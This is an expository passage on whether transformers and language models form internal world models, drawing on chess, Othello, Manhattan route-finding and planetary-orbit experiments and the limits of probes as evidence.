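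Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. In chess, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4 lead to the same position, so a model that represents the board coherently should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. It should also allow different continuations when two positions differ, which they call distinction.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. One model was trained on the shortest routes between pairs of intersections and another on random routes. The researchers tested each model on detours by sometimes replacing the turn it predicted with a random legal one.

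| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (a perfect map scores 100%) | 10% | 50% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |

The probe suggested that both transformers tracked their location, but the one trained on shortest routes could hardly handle detours. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the other transformer's directions, and its streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. That transformer still handled most detours well, so an incoherent map can be good enough for many purposes.

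The same tests help explain the Othello results. Li and colleagues' model trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while their model trained on championship games did badly on both and failed at the first detour. Random play covers a much wider range of positions than expert play, which may be why a network learns more about the rules from it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses its world model to learn a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which it did poorly. The formulas that best fitted its force predictions were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. This test may be too harsh, though. A planet's own mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path,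 so the transformer had little chance to learn that mass from the paths.

Their Othello experiment is more relevant to chess. They took networks that already predicted legal moves and trained them to report the whole board. Many of the reported boards were wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true board. Networks trained to make legal moves may therefore learn only as much of the board as they need for that task.

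### General language models and the board

The networks in these experiments were mostly small and often trained on a single game. Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of leading commercial models. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs only a model's answers. They asked general language models to work out the position from a list of moves, then compared the legal moves in the model's position with those in the true one. Comparing legal moves is more informative than comparing the two descriptions letter by letter, because a small notation error can matter a great deal or hardly at all. The models had trouble keeping a coherent position over long sequences. Newer models play mostly legal moves, though some still lose games by making illegal ones.

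*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) lists three requirements for tracking a situation: a representation of it, an understanding of how each event changes it, and a memory that holds the latest version. A reasoning model can use the text it has already written as the memory, so it may not need an accurate board in its activations.

Chess training seems to matter more than size. Karvonen's network has only 50 million parameters, yet 99.8% of its moves were legal without it writing out any reasoning. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides 10 million games for training different kinds of network to report the exact board position, which should make it easier to separate the effects of training from those of design.

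We can't tell from a wrong answer whether a model lacks an accurate internal representation of the board or has one and fails to use it. Leela's overridden checkmates show that a network can contain the right answer and still give the wrong one. Researchers would need access to a commercial model's activations to find out which explanation applies to it.

### From similar mechanisms to a ranking

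*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats the Othello board as striking evidence that a language model can keep an internal representation of a changing situation. This is a good reply to the claim that such models can only repeat surface patterns, as Leela's look-ahead is to the claim that its network only matches patterns. Both kinds of system can do more than their critics allow, but that doesn't show which is more intelligent.

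An accurate board doesn't settle the ranking either. Stockfish always stores the exact position, but so does a website where two people can play each other, and nobody would call the website more intelligent than a language model because its board is more accurate. The internal board in Karvonen's network is impressive because the network learned it from text, so it is evidence about learning.

If researchers found the same kind of look-ahead in Leela and in a general language model, they would have shown that the two choose chess moves in similar ways. One could still look further ahead or judge the resulting positions better, just as two people can both use long multiplication but differ in how often they get the right answer. The finding also wouldn't show that the two can handle the same range of problems. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the ways that knights, bishops and rooks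 move, and these would be useless for planning a journey.

The mechanism would matter more if the language model also used it for other tasks. If the same components helped to plan chess moves, journeys and proofs, we would have a reason to expect success on planning problems that nobody had tested. We can't test a system on every task, so this kind of evidence could improve an estimate of its generality. We would still need to check it against behaviour, because a probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in a transformer that could barely handle detours.
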